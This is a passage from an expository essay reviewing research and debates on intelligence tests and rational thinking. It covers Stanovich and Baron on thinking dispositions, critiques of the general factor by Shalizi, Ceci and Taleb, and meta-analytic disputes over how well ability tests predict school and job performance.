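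The other problem comes from the computer scientist Hector Levesque, and Stanovich discusses it in his 2009 Scientific American article *Rational and Irrational Thought*. Jack is looking at Anne, but Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

More than 80% of people choose "cannot be determined", because the problem doesn't say whether Anne is married. The correct answer is "yes" whether or not she is. If she is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

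Most people can work through both cases when they know they have to, for instance when "cannot be determined" isn't among the options. Removing an option doesn't increase anyone's mental capacity, so most people who fail the original version must have enough capacity to solve it. They don't use it because the easy answer looks complete.

Missing knowledge may also play a part. Stanovich told Visser that the habit of working through every possibility is hard to classify, because it is partly a disposition and partly a strategy that people can learn. He sees no sharp line between the two kinds of failure, since an error counts as a gap in mindware if the person has learned the relevant rule so poorly that it doesn't come to mind.

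A medical problem shows the effect of missing knowledge more clearly. One person in 1,000 has a certain virus. A test always detects the virus, but it also comes out positive for 5% of people who don't have it. If a person picked at random tests positive, what is the chance that they have the virus? The most common answer is 95%, but the correct answer is about 2%. Out of 1,000 people, the one with the virus tests positive, along with about 50 of the 999 without it, so the chance is one in 51. Unlike the bat-and-ball problem, this one can be hard even for people who think about it carefully, if they were never taught to start from how rare the disease is.

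People make similar mistakes with control groups. Suppose that 200 of 275 treated patients improved, and so did 50 of 65 untreated patients. The untreated patients improved at a higher rate, 77% compared with 73%, but most people conclude that the treatment works because 200 is a large number and most treated patients got better. Stanovich points out that clever people can go through school without being taught these rules.

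People can also learn things that make their reasoning worse, which Stanovich calls contaminated mindware. *A Taxonomy of Bias*, an online article on his categories, mentions a survey of a Canadian club of Mensa, the society for people with very high IQs. Of the members, 44% believed in astrology and 56% in visitors from outer space. The survey shows that a high IQ doesn't always prevent such beliefs, but without figures for people of average IQ, it can't show whether high scorers are better at resisting them. Mensa members may also be unusual in ways other than IQ.

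### Baron's standard for good thinking

Baron has done the most to make the vague advice "use your capacity well" precise. His standard, actively open-minded thinking, applies to any question, and he sets it out in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* (Baron, 2018).

Baron divides thinking into search and inference. People search for possible answers, for evidence, and for goals, which determine how much each piece of evidence matters. Then they infer, using what they found to strengthen or weaken each possible answer. The man with the knee has at least three possible answers: have the operation, exercise, or wait. His evidence includes trials and the surgeon's opinion, and his goals might include walking his daughter down the aisle in June.

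How long he should search depends on what he stands to gain. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that another evening of reading would rightly lead him to decide against the operation, and an unnecessary operation would mean six weeks of recovery. One evening of reading would then save him about eight days of recovery on average. If he has already decided to have the operation whatever he reads, the reading is a waste of time, so more thinking is not always better by this standard.

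The direction of the search matters as much as its length. A search is fair if it is as likely to find evidence against the favoured answer as evidence for it, when both exist. Inference is fair if the thinker gives evidence the same weight whichever side it supports. Baron's main worry is that people look mostly for reasons to keep believing what they already believe.

Baron thinks people's confidence in a belief should depend on how much they have thought about it and how strongly the evidence favors one side. He accepts that people don't have time to examine most of their opinions, but he thinks they should be less confident in the ones they haven't examined.

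Nobody can investigate every question thoroughly, so people must decide whom to trust. Baron suggests looking at how an authority reached its conclusions. Astronomers, unlike astrologers, have standard procedures for challenging each other's claims, so even someone who can't follow the mathematics has a reason to trust astronomers. By this standard, the man could ask whether anyone has seriously tried to prove his surgeon wrong. Baron doesn't think people need to be very clever to do this.

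Psychologists usually measure actively open-minded thinking by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". The answers show what people approve of, which may not be what they do. Stanovich and Toplak also found that the wording of their own questionnaire was unfair to religious people, who tended to think of their faith when an item mentioned revising a "belief", while others could think of something trivial. When another team replaced the word with "opinion", the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief shrank from −0.42 to −0.20. High scores also don't predict resistance to myside bias, the fault the theory is most concerned with.

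### The dispute over the word "intelligence"

An obvious objection is that a disposition to think well is part of being intelligent. Many psychologists define intelligence in ways that include good judgement. *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems* (Sternberg, 2018) argues for a concept that covers common sense, creativity and wisdom as well as analytical ability. Baron, who agrees with Stanovich on most matters, made the same objection in a 1985 book. He defined intelligence as the set of general traits that help people achieve their goals, whatever those goals are, and saw no reason to include mental speed but leave out open-mindedness.

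Stanovich replies that broadening the word "intelligence" to include wisdom and common sense has the opposite effect from the one advocates of doing so want. After a century of testing, people associate the word with IQ, so the broader usage adds to the prestige of IQ tests, which measure neither quality. It also hides the difference between intelligence and good judgement. If intelligence included good judgement by definition, it would be a contradiction to say that a clever person had done something foolish, yet everyone understands that statement. Stanovich and West see no scientific purpose in merging two concepts that researchers can measure separately.

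This is persuasive as a point about words, and a reader could accept it whatever they believe about how the mind works. But Baron also makes a factual argument, which changing the vocabulary does not answer. He thinks IQ tests already measure dispositions to some extent, because people who check their answers get more of them right.

As evidence, he describes an experiment by the psychologist Otto Selz with children aged 11 to 13. They took an intelligence test that included stories with missing words, verbal analogies and number series. One group then trained for an hour on each of two days, using only the stories, and learned to check each possible word against everything the story required. On a second test, these children did substantially better on every kind of problem, including those they hadn't practised. Two hours of lessons can hardly have increased their mental capacity, so they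 had probably become more critical of the first answer that occurred to them. The experiment doesn't show that the gains lasted, but it suggests that scores reflect habits as well as capacity.

A sceptic could go further than Baron and argue that the tests capture nearly all of good thinking. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne and colleagues (2021) raise the possibility that rationality is just the use of fluid intelligence, since reasoning puzzles are mostly new to the people who solve them.

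Baron's distinction between the amount of search and its direction suggests that IQ tests are most likely to miss bias in its direction. Patience helps people solve matrix problems, so IQ scores probably reflect some of it. But test takers don't care which figure turns out to be correct, so these problems can't show whether they search fairly when they prefer one answer.

### What the view predicts

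Stanovich's position allows that general ability is one cause of true beliefs, since capacity is one of his requirements for a rational answer, but not that it is the only cause. If he is right, people with the same IQ should differ in accuracy, and their thinking dispositions and mindware should predict who does better. If measures of these did not improve predictions once IQ was known, his model would not need the reflective mind.

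High scorers should also have a larger advantage when someone has stated the problem and warned that it needs thought than when people must notice this for themselves. Teaching should improve accuracy even if IQ stays the same. For example, people who learn to ask about base rates should do better on questions where base rates matter.

The view faces a further difficulty over a lifetime of problems. Stanovich told Visser in a second interview, *Interview with Keith Stanovich (2016)*, that he doesn't expect rationality to have a general factor like that of intelligence. He compares it to driving, where braking, cornering and knowing the rules all prevent accidents but need not be a single skill. If rationality is made up of separate skills, a person's strengths and weaknesses in them partly cancel out over many problems, so general ability predicts the total better. In the earlier example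 of a hundred problems, general ability had a correlation of 0.67 with the total when a second general trait mattered as much. If that trait is replaced with ten unrelated skills, each of which matters just as much but only for a tenth of the problems, the correlation rises to 0.87.

If good judgement is a collection of unrelated skills, IQ could still be the best single predictor of who is right most often. Stanovich's view matters much more in practice if some disposition affects a person's judgement on nearly every question, and the leading candidate is actively open-minded thinking.

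## The view that test scores say little about judgement outside the test

Stanovich thinks intelligence tests measure something important but miss something equally important. Other critics think less of the tests. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that the general factor is an ability. Stephen Ceci, a psychologist at Cornell University, found men with low IQs who reasoned in very complicated ways about horse races. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability and risk, thinks IQ scores identify people with serious difficulties but give almost no information about anyone else. Like many others, he also complains that the tests predict success only because schools and employers use similar tests to decide who gets ahead.

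### A factor without an ability

*g, a Statistical Myth* (Shalizi, 2007) relies on an algebraic result. If every test in a battery correlates positively with every other, some weighted total of the scores must correlate positively with all of them, whatever caused the correlations. In the earlier example, matrices, number series and vocabulary correlated with each other at 0.56, 0.42 and 0.48. The sum of the three scores correlates 0.81 with matrices, 0.84 with number series and 0.78 with vocabulary. These correlations have to be positive, because each test is part of the sum and correlates positively with the other two parts.

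The best weighted total must also account for much of the variation. If *k* tests have an average correlation of *r* with each other, it accounts for at least (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation, which is 37% for ten tests with an average correlation of 0.3. Shalizi illustrated this by randomly generating a thousand sets of positive correlations between five imaginary tests. A single factor accounted for 47% of the variation on average.

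Similarly, in Shalizi's factor analysis of car models, the first factor rises with price, length, weight and horsepower and falls with fuel economy, so it roughly measures a car's size. It is a useful summary, but it isn't a physical part of the car.

Godfrey Thomson's idea that each test draws on a large pool of small mental elements shows how a general factor could appear without a general ability. Suppose the elements are unrelated and each test uses a random selection of them. Two tests then correlate because they share some elements, and the expected correlation is √(*pq*), where *p* and *q* are the shares of the pool that the two tests use. If matrices use 49% of the pool, number series 64% and vocabulary 36%, the correlations are √(0.49 × 0.64) = 0.56, √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 and √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48. A single factor would also explain these three correlations perfectly, so a psychologist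 could not tell from the correlations alone which explanation was true.

Shalizi built a larger version, with 11 tests, 2,766 unrelated abilities and 1,000 simulated people. Every test used at least 232 abilities, so no one ability dominated. A single factor still described 48% of the variation, and the results passed a standard statistical check for having only one factor. Over a thousand repetitions, the factor described 29% on average.

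Two newer theories also assume no general ability. In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the theory that abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. For example, a child with a good memory picks up more words, and knowing more words makes stories easier to remember. If two abilities have unrelated natural limits that vary equally across people, and each ends up at its own limit plus 0.3 times the level of the other, they will correlate at 2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3²) = 0.55 in adults.

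Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway published the other theory, process overlap theory, in 2016. They think nearly all tests draw on a few processes that control attention and working memory, and on others specific to words, numbers or shapes. The shared processes act as a bottleneck, so someone who loses track of the steps will fail a matrix item however well they process shapes. On this theory, the general factor summarizes the effects of several processes and does not correspond to any one of them.

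The main reply is that tests don't have to correlate positively, though a first factor is guaranteed when they do. Shalizi attributes the positive correlations partly to test designers accepting a new test only if it correlates well with the old ones. The blogger Dalliard answers in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* that, if so, a designer who tried to measure several independent abilities should get tests that correlate at zero or below. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to measure separate abilities in the 1930s, but his tests correlated positively. Clearer Thinking's riddles and games also correlated positively.

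These results still don't show what causes the correlations. Shalizi admits that his simulated tests, based on Thomson's model, passed a check for a single factor that real test batteries, such as the widely used Wechsler IQ scale, fail. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (2023) concludes that models with and without a general factor can both account for the correlations, and that statistics alone cannot settle which is right.

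Scores can predict things whichever model is right. Shalizi accepts this, though he thinks people exaggerate how well they do so. In Thomson's model, a long and varied battery measures roughly the sum of the whole pool. Performance on a real problem that drew on a quarter of the pool, and on nothing else, would correlate 0.5 with that sum, because the correlation is the square root of the share. Similarly, a family's total wealth helps predict whether they can cope with a lost job, even though it is made up of separate things: a house, savings and a car. Shalizi suggests that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life even better than IQ does, and nobody would take that as evidence of a single underlying trait.

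The argument is a serious objection to the claim that the general factor is one ability to get things right, but it does not settle whether high scorers hold truer beliefs. The cause of the general factor matters more to anyone who hopes to make people more accurate, because if Thomson was right, training would improve only the elements that people exercised.

### Racegoers and practical intelligence

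In *A Day at the Races* (1986), Ceci and his colleague Jeffrey Liker reported on 30 men who regularly went to a harness-racing track. They tested how well the men could predict the odds at the start of a race from the information in the printed programme. Fourteen did well enough to count as experts and 16 did not. Both groups averaged about 100 on the Wechsler scale.

Each man then set odds for 50 pairs of horses described by facts such as past speed, and Ceci and Liker used his answers to work out how he had combined the facts. The non-experts mostly counted each fact separately. The experts let one fact change the importance of another, as when someone gives a slow time less weight because the track was muddy. Experts with low IQs reasoned in more complicated ways than non-experts with high IQs, and Ceci and Liker concluded that IQ was unrelated to this kind of complexity.

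In 1988, the psychologists Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry questioned how Ceci and Liker had chosen the men, whether the study's measures were reliable, and whether so small a group could support the conclusion. Ceci and Liker rejected the criticism, but the size of the group is a real problem. With 30 people, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.36 and 0.36. With the 14 experts alone, the range is about −0.53 to 0.53.

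The study's two tasks also don't show whether the men who did well on them backed more winners. The first tested how well they predicted starting odds. Those odds reflect what the other bettors think, so predicting them well means understanding the crowd, which is often but not always right about the horses. The second measured how complicated the men's reasoning was.

Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, argue that researchers who compare experts often miss the link between ability and skill because experts differ too little from each other. This narrowing of differences in a selected group is called range restriction. Suppose IQ correlates 0.5 with skill at physics in the whole population, but only people who score above 120 become physicists. The correlation among physicists would then be about 0.23, and a small study could easily fail to detect it. This problem applies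 less directly to the racegoers, whose IQs were average overall and in some cases low.

However, low scorers who keep going to the races for years may be unusually good at it for their IQ. A much larger study from the University of Eastern Finland covered more than 15,000 men who took an IQ test during military service. Those with higher numerical scores were more likely to bet on horses, chose more complicated bets and spent more money. This suggests that IQ affects who takes up betting on horses, but not that high scorers are better at it.

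In the later paper *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn report that people don't apply this kind of knowledge to an unfamiliar setting until someone points out the similarity. A sceptic can take this to mean that good judgement is specific to particular subjects. But if people have to learn each subject almost from scratch, those who learn faster will know more subjects, and Jensen and Gottfredson think general ability makes people learn faster.

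Whether IQ or knowledge of the subject better predicts correct judgement depends on how broad the outcome is. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* argues, against Spearman's indifference of the indicator, that the best predictors match the outcome in breadth and content unless the outcome is extremely broad. For example, how long people have studied horses is a better predictor of who will pick the winner of a race than their IQ is, but IQ is more useful for predicting who will be right about a hundred questions on unrelated subjects.

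Robert Sternberg, whose broader concept of intelligence Stanovich rejected, went further than Ceci. In *Practical Intelligence in Everyday Life* (2000), he and his colleagues argued that practical intelligence is distinct from academic intelligence and predicts success at least as well. Their evidence came mostly from tests of tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job without being taught. In these tests, a sales representative or army officer reads about a difficult situation at work and rates several ways of handling it. People score higher when their ratings are closer to those of successful colleagues.

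Gottfredson (2003) replied in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* that Sternberg's theory seemed plausible only to readers who ignored considerable evidence against it, and that its empirical claims relied on "selective reporting of results". The design of the tests also makes the claims hard to prove, because someone who does well on a test about selling may simply have learned a lot about selling, which doesn't require a second general ability. Sternberg would need to show that people who have more of one kind of tacit knowledge also have more of many other kinds, and that IQ doesn't account for this.

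Tests of tacit knowledge are also a doubtful guide to whether someone's beliefs are true, because they are scored against the answers of successful colleagues. If experienced managers share a mistaken idea about what motivates their staff, a newcomer who knows better will lose marks. But for many of these situations, agreement with experienced people is the best standard available.

### Above the average

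In *IQ is largely a pseudoscientific swindle* (2019), Taleb mainly argues that a correlation can come entirely from one end of the scale. Suppose every IQ point below 100 lowers a person's performance by the same amount, while points above 100 make no difference. If nothing else affected performance, the correlation would be 0.86. With enough random variation added, it would be 0.5. A psychologist who assumed a linear relationship would then give a person with an IQ of 130 a 79% chance of doing better than a person with an IQ of 100, when the true figure was 50%.

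Taleb's other mathematical argument concerns fat-tailed distributions, in which a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Wealth is distributed this way, but IQ scores are not. If one person in a sample of a thousand owns more than the other 999 together, the correlation between IQ and wealth depends largely on that person's score, and a new sample could give a very different correlation.

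He also thinks that tests reward the wrong habits. In real life, a sensible person who hears a question wonders why the other person is asking, and often concludes that the question has no answer. A test-taker who did this would score badly. People who see patterns everywhere do well on matrix problems, but in daily life many of the patterns they notice are due to chance.

The argument about the two ends of the scale is the easiest to check. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) compared ability in youth with education, work, health and social life years later in four representative groups of Americans and Britons, 48,558 people in all. It found no threshold above which higher scores stopped helping. Straight lines explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation, depending on the outcome, and allowing for curves explained another 0.1% on average.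 In the example where IQ matters only below 100, a straight line would explain 25% and a simple curve another 8%.

Taleb responded that the paper had settled the argument in his favour, because IQ explained so little. His table split people at various IQ thresholds and showed that between 83% and 100% of the variation was unexplained. In *Nassim Taleb is still wrong about IQ*, a combative article in the magazine Aporia, Carl objects that this is a different claim from the original one. For one outcome, the table implied that IQ explained 7% of the variation below an IQ of 100 and 12% above it, while Brown and colleagues had found about 26% for everyone together.

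Range restriction accounts for most of the difference. If a straight line explains 26% of the variance in the whole population, it will explain only about 11% within each half, because people in the same half differ less in IQ. The figure in Taleb's table was higher for IQs above 100 than for those below, the opposite of what he had argued. He is right, however, that many of the effects are small and that someone's IQ leaves most of what happens to them unexplained, partly because some of it is luck.

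The evidence on income is more complicated. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. This finding is about how able the highest earners are, while Taleb's claim is about how much extra ability adds to earnings, so it supports him less than many readers would think. Ability could level off among top earners even if each extra IQ point still raised a person's expected income, for example if most very able people became well-paid engineers while the very highest salaries went to well-connected people of more ordinary ability.

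Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, looked at both directions with similar military data from Finland and found no levelling off in either. Men around the 90th percentile of earnings scored on average at about the 68th percentile on the cognitive test, and those in the top 1% scored at the 80th. In a later paper, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö found much the same pattern in Norway. Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. He also found that a military questionnaire on traits such as self-confidence had a very similar relationship with earnings, including among the highest earners.

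The best evidence about very high scores comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which followed Americans who scored in the top 1% on a university admission test in mathematics at the age of 13. Carl reports that the top quarter of this group later earned more doctorates, filed more patents and published more scientific papers than the bottom quarter. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) analysed Clearer Thinking's sample in *Does IQ predict outcomes only on the "left" side*. IQ correlated 0.20 with school grades among people who scored above 108 and −0.02 among those who scored below 92. For income, the correlations were 0.08 and −0.04. All these correlations are weak and the outcomes were self-reported, but they don't support the idea that scores matter only at the bottom.

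Fat tails are a real problem for wealth, but researchers can avoid it by comparing people's ranks instead of their money, as Terviö did. They hardly affect the accuracy of beliefs, because the penalty for a bad forecast has an upper limit, so no single forecast can outweigh a thousand others. The harm from an error has no such limit, though. An investor can be right 99 times, then lose everything, and still have a good Brier score. Taleb is more interested in that kind of failure. Brown and colleagues' results don't rule out a threshold above which higher test scores stop predicting better judgement, because they concern education and earnings rather than accuracy, and some forecasting research suggests that tests are more informative about weak forecasters than about good ones.

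### Gatekeepers

Taleb thinks IQ predicts success much as height would if universities admitted only tall people. Tall people would then have more degrees and better jobs, so height would predict income very well, though it would have nothing to do with anyone's work. Medical schools choose students by tests that resemble IQ tests, so doctors have high IQs, and doctors earn a lot.

Much of this is true. Wai, Brown and Chabris (2018), in *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research and Policy*, treat American university admission tests as measures of general ability, so researchers who count a degree as evidence that IQ matters are partly counting the effect of these tests on admission. Taleb gives the correlation of about 0.5 between scores and success in military training as the best result for IQ, but he thinks even this looks circular, because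 training is itself a series of tests.

Selection into a profession can make IQ look more important for entry than it is. It can also make IQ look less important than it is for performance within the profession, because the people admitted have a narrower range of scores (range restriction).

The link between test scores and health is harder to explain by gatekeeping, because nobody has to pass an exam to avoid illness. *Personality and Other Lifelong Influences on Older-Age Health and Wellbeing* describes research in which intelligence at age 12 predicted doctor visits, sick leave and self-reported health at 52, and other research linking early scores to longer life. *Cognitive Ability in Late Adolescence and Disability Pension in Middle Age* followed Swedish men and examined whether they later became unable to work, which no school or employer decides by test. Gatekeeping could still explain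 part of the link, since a boy with low scores may leave school early, spend thirty years lifting heavy loads and injure his back.

Personal finance comes closer to everyday judgement. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, used a British study that tested children at age 10 and asked 5,858 of them about their finances in their forties. Childhood ability correlated 0.13 with savings, 0.22 with having an investment account and 0.23 with having a pension plan. Some of this reflects higher pay, but they found that ability still mattered after they took income into account. People with low or high scores borrowed less than people in between. Those with low scores may have borrowed less because banks would not lend to them, so a small debt isn't always a sign of good judgement.

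The objection applies least to outcomes where everyone answers the same questions and the answers are checked against what happens. Forecasts of next year's inflation are an example, since people don't need a degree to make one and the inflation rate doesn't depend on who made the forecast.

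## How well test scores predict performance at school and work

In national school examinations, every candidate in a subject answers the same questions, and examiners check the answers against a marking scheme. Employers rarely have anything like this and mostly rely on a manager's opinion of each worker. Published correlations between ability tests and success at school or work range from about 0.1 to 0.81. Researchers largely agree about the raw data but disagree about how to measure success, whom to compare and how far to correct the results.

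### Examinations and grades

The highest correlation comes from England. *Intelligence and educational achievement* (Deary, Strand and colleagues, 2007) followed more than 70,000 children who took a battery of reasoning tests at age 11 and national examinations in 25 subjects at 16. A general factor calculated from the reasoning tests correlated 0.81 with one calculated from the examination results. At that level, if two children are picked at random, the one who scores higher on the reasoning factor also scores higher on the examination factor about 80% of the time.

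General ability helped in all 25 subjects, but by very different amounts. It explained 58.6% of the variation in mathematics results, 48% in English and 18.1% in art and design, which correspond to correlations of 0.77, 0.69 and 0.43.

The correlation of 0.81 is between two factors, each of which pools many results, so lucky guesses and bad days largely cancel out. The children were also a broad sample of their age group, before any school or employer had selected the strongest. A teacher using one test score to predict a child's mark in one examination can expect a weaker relationship.

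Ordinary school achievement is harder to predict. *The Relative Importance of Intelligence and Motivation as Predictors of School Achievement* (Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath, 2018) pooled 74 studies of 80,145 people. Achievement correlated 0.44 with intelligence and 0.27 with motivation, and the two predictors correlated only 0.17 with each other. Together they explained 24% of the variation in achievement, compared with 19% for intelligence alone. *Types of Intelligence and Academic Performance*, a review of 27 studies with 42,061 people, found a correlation of 0.37 between intelligence and achievement. Correlations are lower still at university, where admission has already narrowed the differences between students. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Wonderlic Test Scores and School Success* (Robie, Rashe and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on the Wonderlic, a brief ability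 test, correlated 0.27 with undergraduate grades, or 0.33 after correction, and only 0.09 with whether students stayed on.

Marks also depend on things that ability tests don't measure. The girls in the English study scored no higher than the boys on general ability, yet they did better in nearly every subject, possibly because they worked more steadily.

### The two corrections

Psychologists who study hiring usually start with the correlation between workers' test scores and their supervisors' ratings. They then make up to two adjustments.

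The first is for error in the criterion. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, so a rating partly reflects who gave it. If *r* is the observed correlation and *r*ᵧᵧ is the reliability of the ratings (the share of their variation that reflects stable differences between workers), the corrected correlation is

*r*₁ = *r* / √*r*ᵧᵧ

The second is for range restriction. People who hold a job usually differ less in ability than the people who applied for it, and this hides part of the relationship. Let *u* be the standard deviation of test scores among the workers divided by the standard deviation among the applicants. Then

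*r*₂ = (*r*₁/*u*) / √(1 + *r*₁²(1/*u*² − 1))

If the observed correlation is 0.25, the reliability of the ratings is 0.60 and *u* is 0.67, the first formula gives 0.25/0.775 = 0.32. In the second, the numerator is 0.32/0.67 = 0.48 and the denominator is 1.06, which gives 0.45, nearly double the observed correlation.

These numbers are close to the real ones. In 1983 John Hunter analysed the General Aptitude Test Battery, which American employment offices used to refer unemployed people to jobs. The average observed correlation between test scores and job performance was about 0.25, and Hunter put *u* at 0.67. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, used his analysis to estimate a correlation of 0.51, which became the standard figure for how well general mental ability predicts job performance. It is a little higher than 0.45 partly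 because it applies to jobs of medium complexity.

The first correction, for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings, makes only a small difference to the dispute. Researchers have long used reliabilities of 0.52 or 0.60 for these ratings. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found 0.65 overall, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for everyone else. An observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.35 with a reliability of 0.52, 0.32 with 0.60, and 0.31 with 0.65.

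### Workers hired without the test

In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reduced the estimate from 0.51 to 0.31. They accept both formulas but object to the value of *u*. They admit that they had used and taught the older way of applying the second formula.

Calculating *u* requires test scores from all applicants, including those the firm rejected, but about 80% of studies test people who already work for the firm. Researchers generally calculated *u* from the few studies that had applicant data and then applied it to all the studies. In one European meta-analysis, only 20 of 120 studies reported the ratio, and 78% covered current employees. The two corrections together raised the meta-analysis's estimate from 0.29 to 0.62.

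Sackett and colleagues think this is a mistake because firms hired their current employees by some other method. Suppose a firm hires the better half of its applicants after interviews. Among the people it hires, the standard deviation of interview performance falls to 0.60 of what it was among applicants. Their test scores narrow only to the extent that interview performance and test scores go together. If the two correlate at ρ, then

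*u* = √(1 − ρ²(1 − 0.60²))

If a firm hires by a method that correlates 0.5 with the ability test (ρ = 0.5), about the highest correlation for any other common hiring method, *u* is 0.92. Hiring only the top 5% would lower it to 0.89. To reach Hunter's 0.67, the firm would have to use a method that correlated about 0.9 with the test and reject more than half of applicants.

Some researchers had no applicant data and estimated *u* from the share of applicants that firms hired, assuming that firms hired on test scores alone. Sackett and colleagues checked this method against records from 174 American colleges, which made offers to 62% of applicants on average. If the colleges had based those offers only on the SAT, an admission test, the spread of scores among applicants would have been 1.54 times the spread among students, but it was actually 1.2 times.

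The group therefore makes the second correction only when it has sound information about the applicants. It prefers a slight underestimate to a possibly large overestimate. The table shows how much the corrected correlation depends on *u* in the example above, where the observed correlation is 0.25 and the reliability is 0.60.

| Value of *u* | Where it comes from | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
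| 1 | No second correction | 0.32 |
| 0.92 | The firm hired the better half by a method that correlates 0.5 with the test | 0.35 |
| 0.74 | Hunter's figure, adjusted because applicants for one job vary about 10% less than the whole workforce | 0.42 |
| 0.67 | Hunter's figure | 0.45 |

### The replies

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute each step of that rationale. They think a correlation as high as 0.9 between ability and the real basis for hiring is plausible. They point to studies in which firms hired 30% of applicants or fewer, so heavy selection may not be unusual. They also argue that Sackett's group understated the effect of range restriction by relying on a particular correction method. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, replied that they do favour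 correcting when the necessary information exists, and consider heavy restriction possible but uncommon.

A more damaging reply, from Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, is that the manual for the General Aptitude Test Battery lists a standard deviation for every sample. Hunter used those figures, and a quick check by Ones and Viswesvaran appeared to confirm his ratio of 0.67. They add that firms dismiss weak workers and promote strong ones, which narrows the range of scores at both ends even if nobody was hired on a test. But 264 later studies with the same battery gave a ratio of 0.94, which is hard to reconcile with Hunter's.

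The critics of the revision disagree on why the early samples had such a narrow range of ability. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, thinks people tend to move into jobs that match their ability, so the workers in any one job are similar in ability even if employers don't test applicants. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, doubt this because people are poor judges of their own ability. They found that only 4% of the early studies involved jobs that required a degree, and they know of no solid explanation for the narrow range.

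Ones and Viswesvaran, like Cucina and Hayes, point out that studies of applicants and studies of current employees find similar observed correlations between test scores and job performance. In one large set of clerical jobs, the correlation was 0.23 for applicants and 0.21 for current employees. If the applicant studies had much heavier range restriction, their correlations should have been noticeably lower. This suggests that the two kinds of study have about the same amount of restriction, but it doesn't show whether that amount is large or small.

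Part of the disagreement is about which group of people the estimate should describe. An employer wants to know how well a test separates the people who have applied, many of whom have similar schooling. For this purpose the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth. But Cucina and Hayes note that the employment offices used the battery for career guidance, so the relevant group was the whole American workforce. The question of how much ability matters among people in general also requires the wider group, so Hunter's comparison suits it better. That answer relies on extrapolation, however, because it covers people who never did the job.

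### Complexity and the newer studies

Ones and Viswesvaran recommend separate figures for jobs of different complexity. They take them from 425 of the early studies:

| Type of job | Studies | Observed correlation | Both corrections, direct formula | Both corrections, indirect formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 36 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Complex setting-up work | 17 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
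| Technical and skilled | 151 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Semiskilled | 201 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Unskilled | 20 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The direct formula, given above, assumes that employers chose people by their test scores. The indirect formula is for cases where they chose by something else that nobody recorded. It produces much higher estimates but requires a strong assumption. According to *Revisiting Case IV*, the unrecorded basis for hiring must have no relationship of its own with performance, and researchers can't test whether this is true. A firm that hires for diligence as well as intelligence would violate this assumption.

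The observed correlations also rise, from 0.13 at the bottom of the table to 0.32 at the top, so the increase doesn't depend on either formula. Gottfredson relies on this pattern.

Most of these data are more than forty years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 workers, and found an average observed correlation of 0.16. Correcting for error in the ratings, and for range restriction only in the studies that had tested applicants, raised it to 0.22. At 0.22, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen workers performs better 57% of the time, compared with 67% at 0.51.

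Ones and Viswesvaran had already criticized an early version of this research. They argue that most specialists considered the matter settled by 2000, so researchers may since have published mainly surprising results, or studies meant to show that some new test improves on predictions from ability tests alone. Cucina and Hayes find it odd that ability tests would have become worse at predicting performance even though work has become more complicated.

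Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental ability Validity Coefficients*, analysed 649 correlations between ability and job performance from four periods. The correlations fell sharply over time, with and without correction. The share of variation in performance explained by ability ranged from 42.3% to 2.6%, equivalent to correlations of 0.65 and 0.16. Meanwhile, applicants for any given occupation became more alike in ability. Steel and Fariborzi attribute this to rising education, since employers who require a degree have already sorted people by ability before anyone takes a test. If they are right, ability could matter as much as ever despite a low correlation among today's applicants.

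Their result also supports Sackett's advice on hiring, because it suggests that range restriction between today's applicants and workers is minimal in about three quarters of cases. Berry, Lievens and colleagues, in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, go further and estimate that an employer who already uses methods such as structured interviews loses little or no accuracy by dropping the ability test. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), including Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, have since again argued for using such tests in hiring and admissions, in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*. The two sides still disagree widely about how well the tests predict performance, but both think they predict it to some extent.

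### Occupation and income

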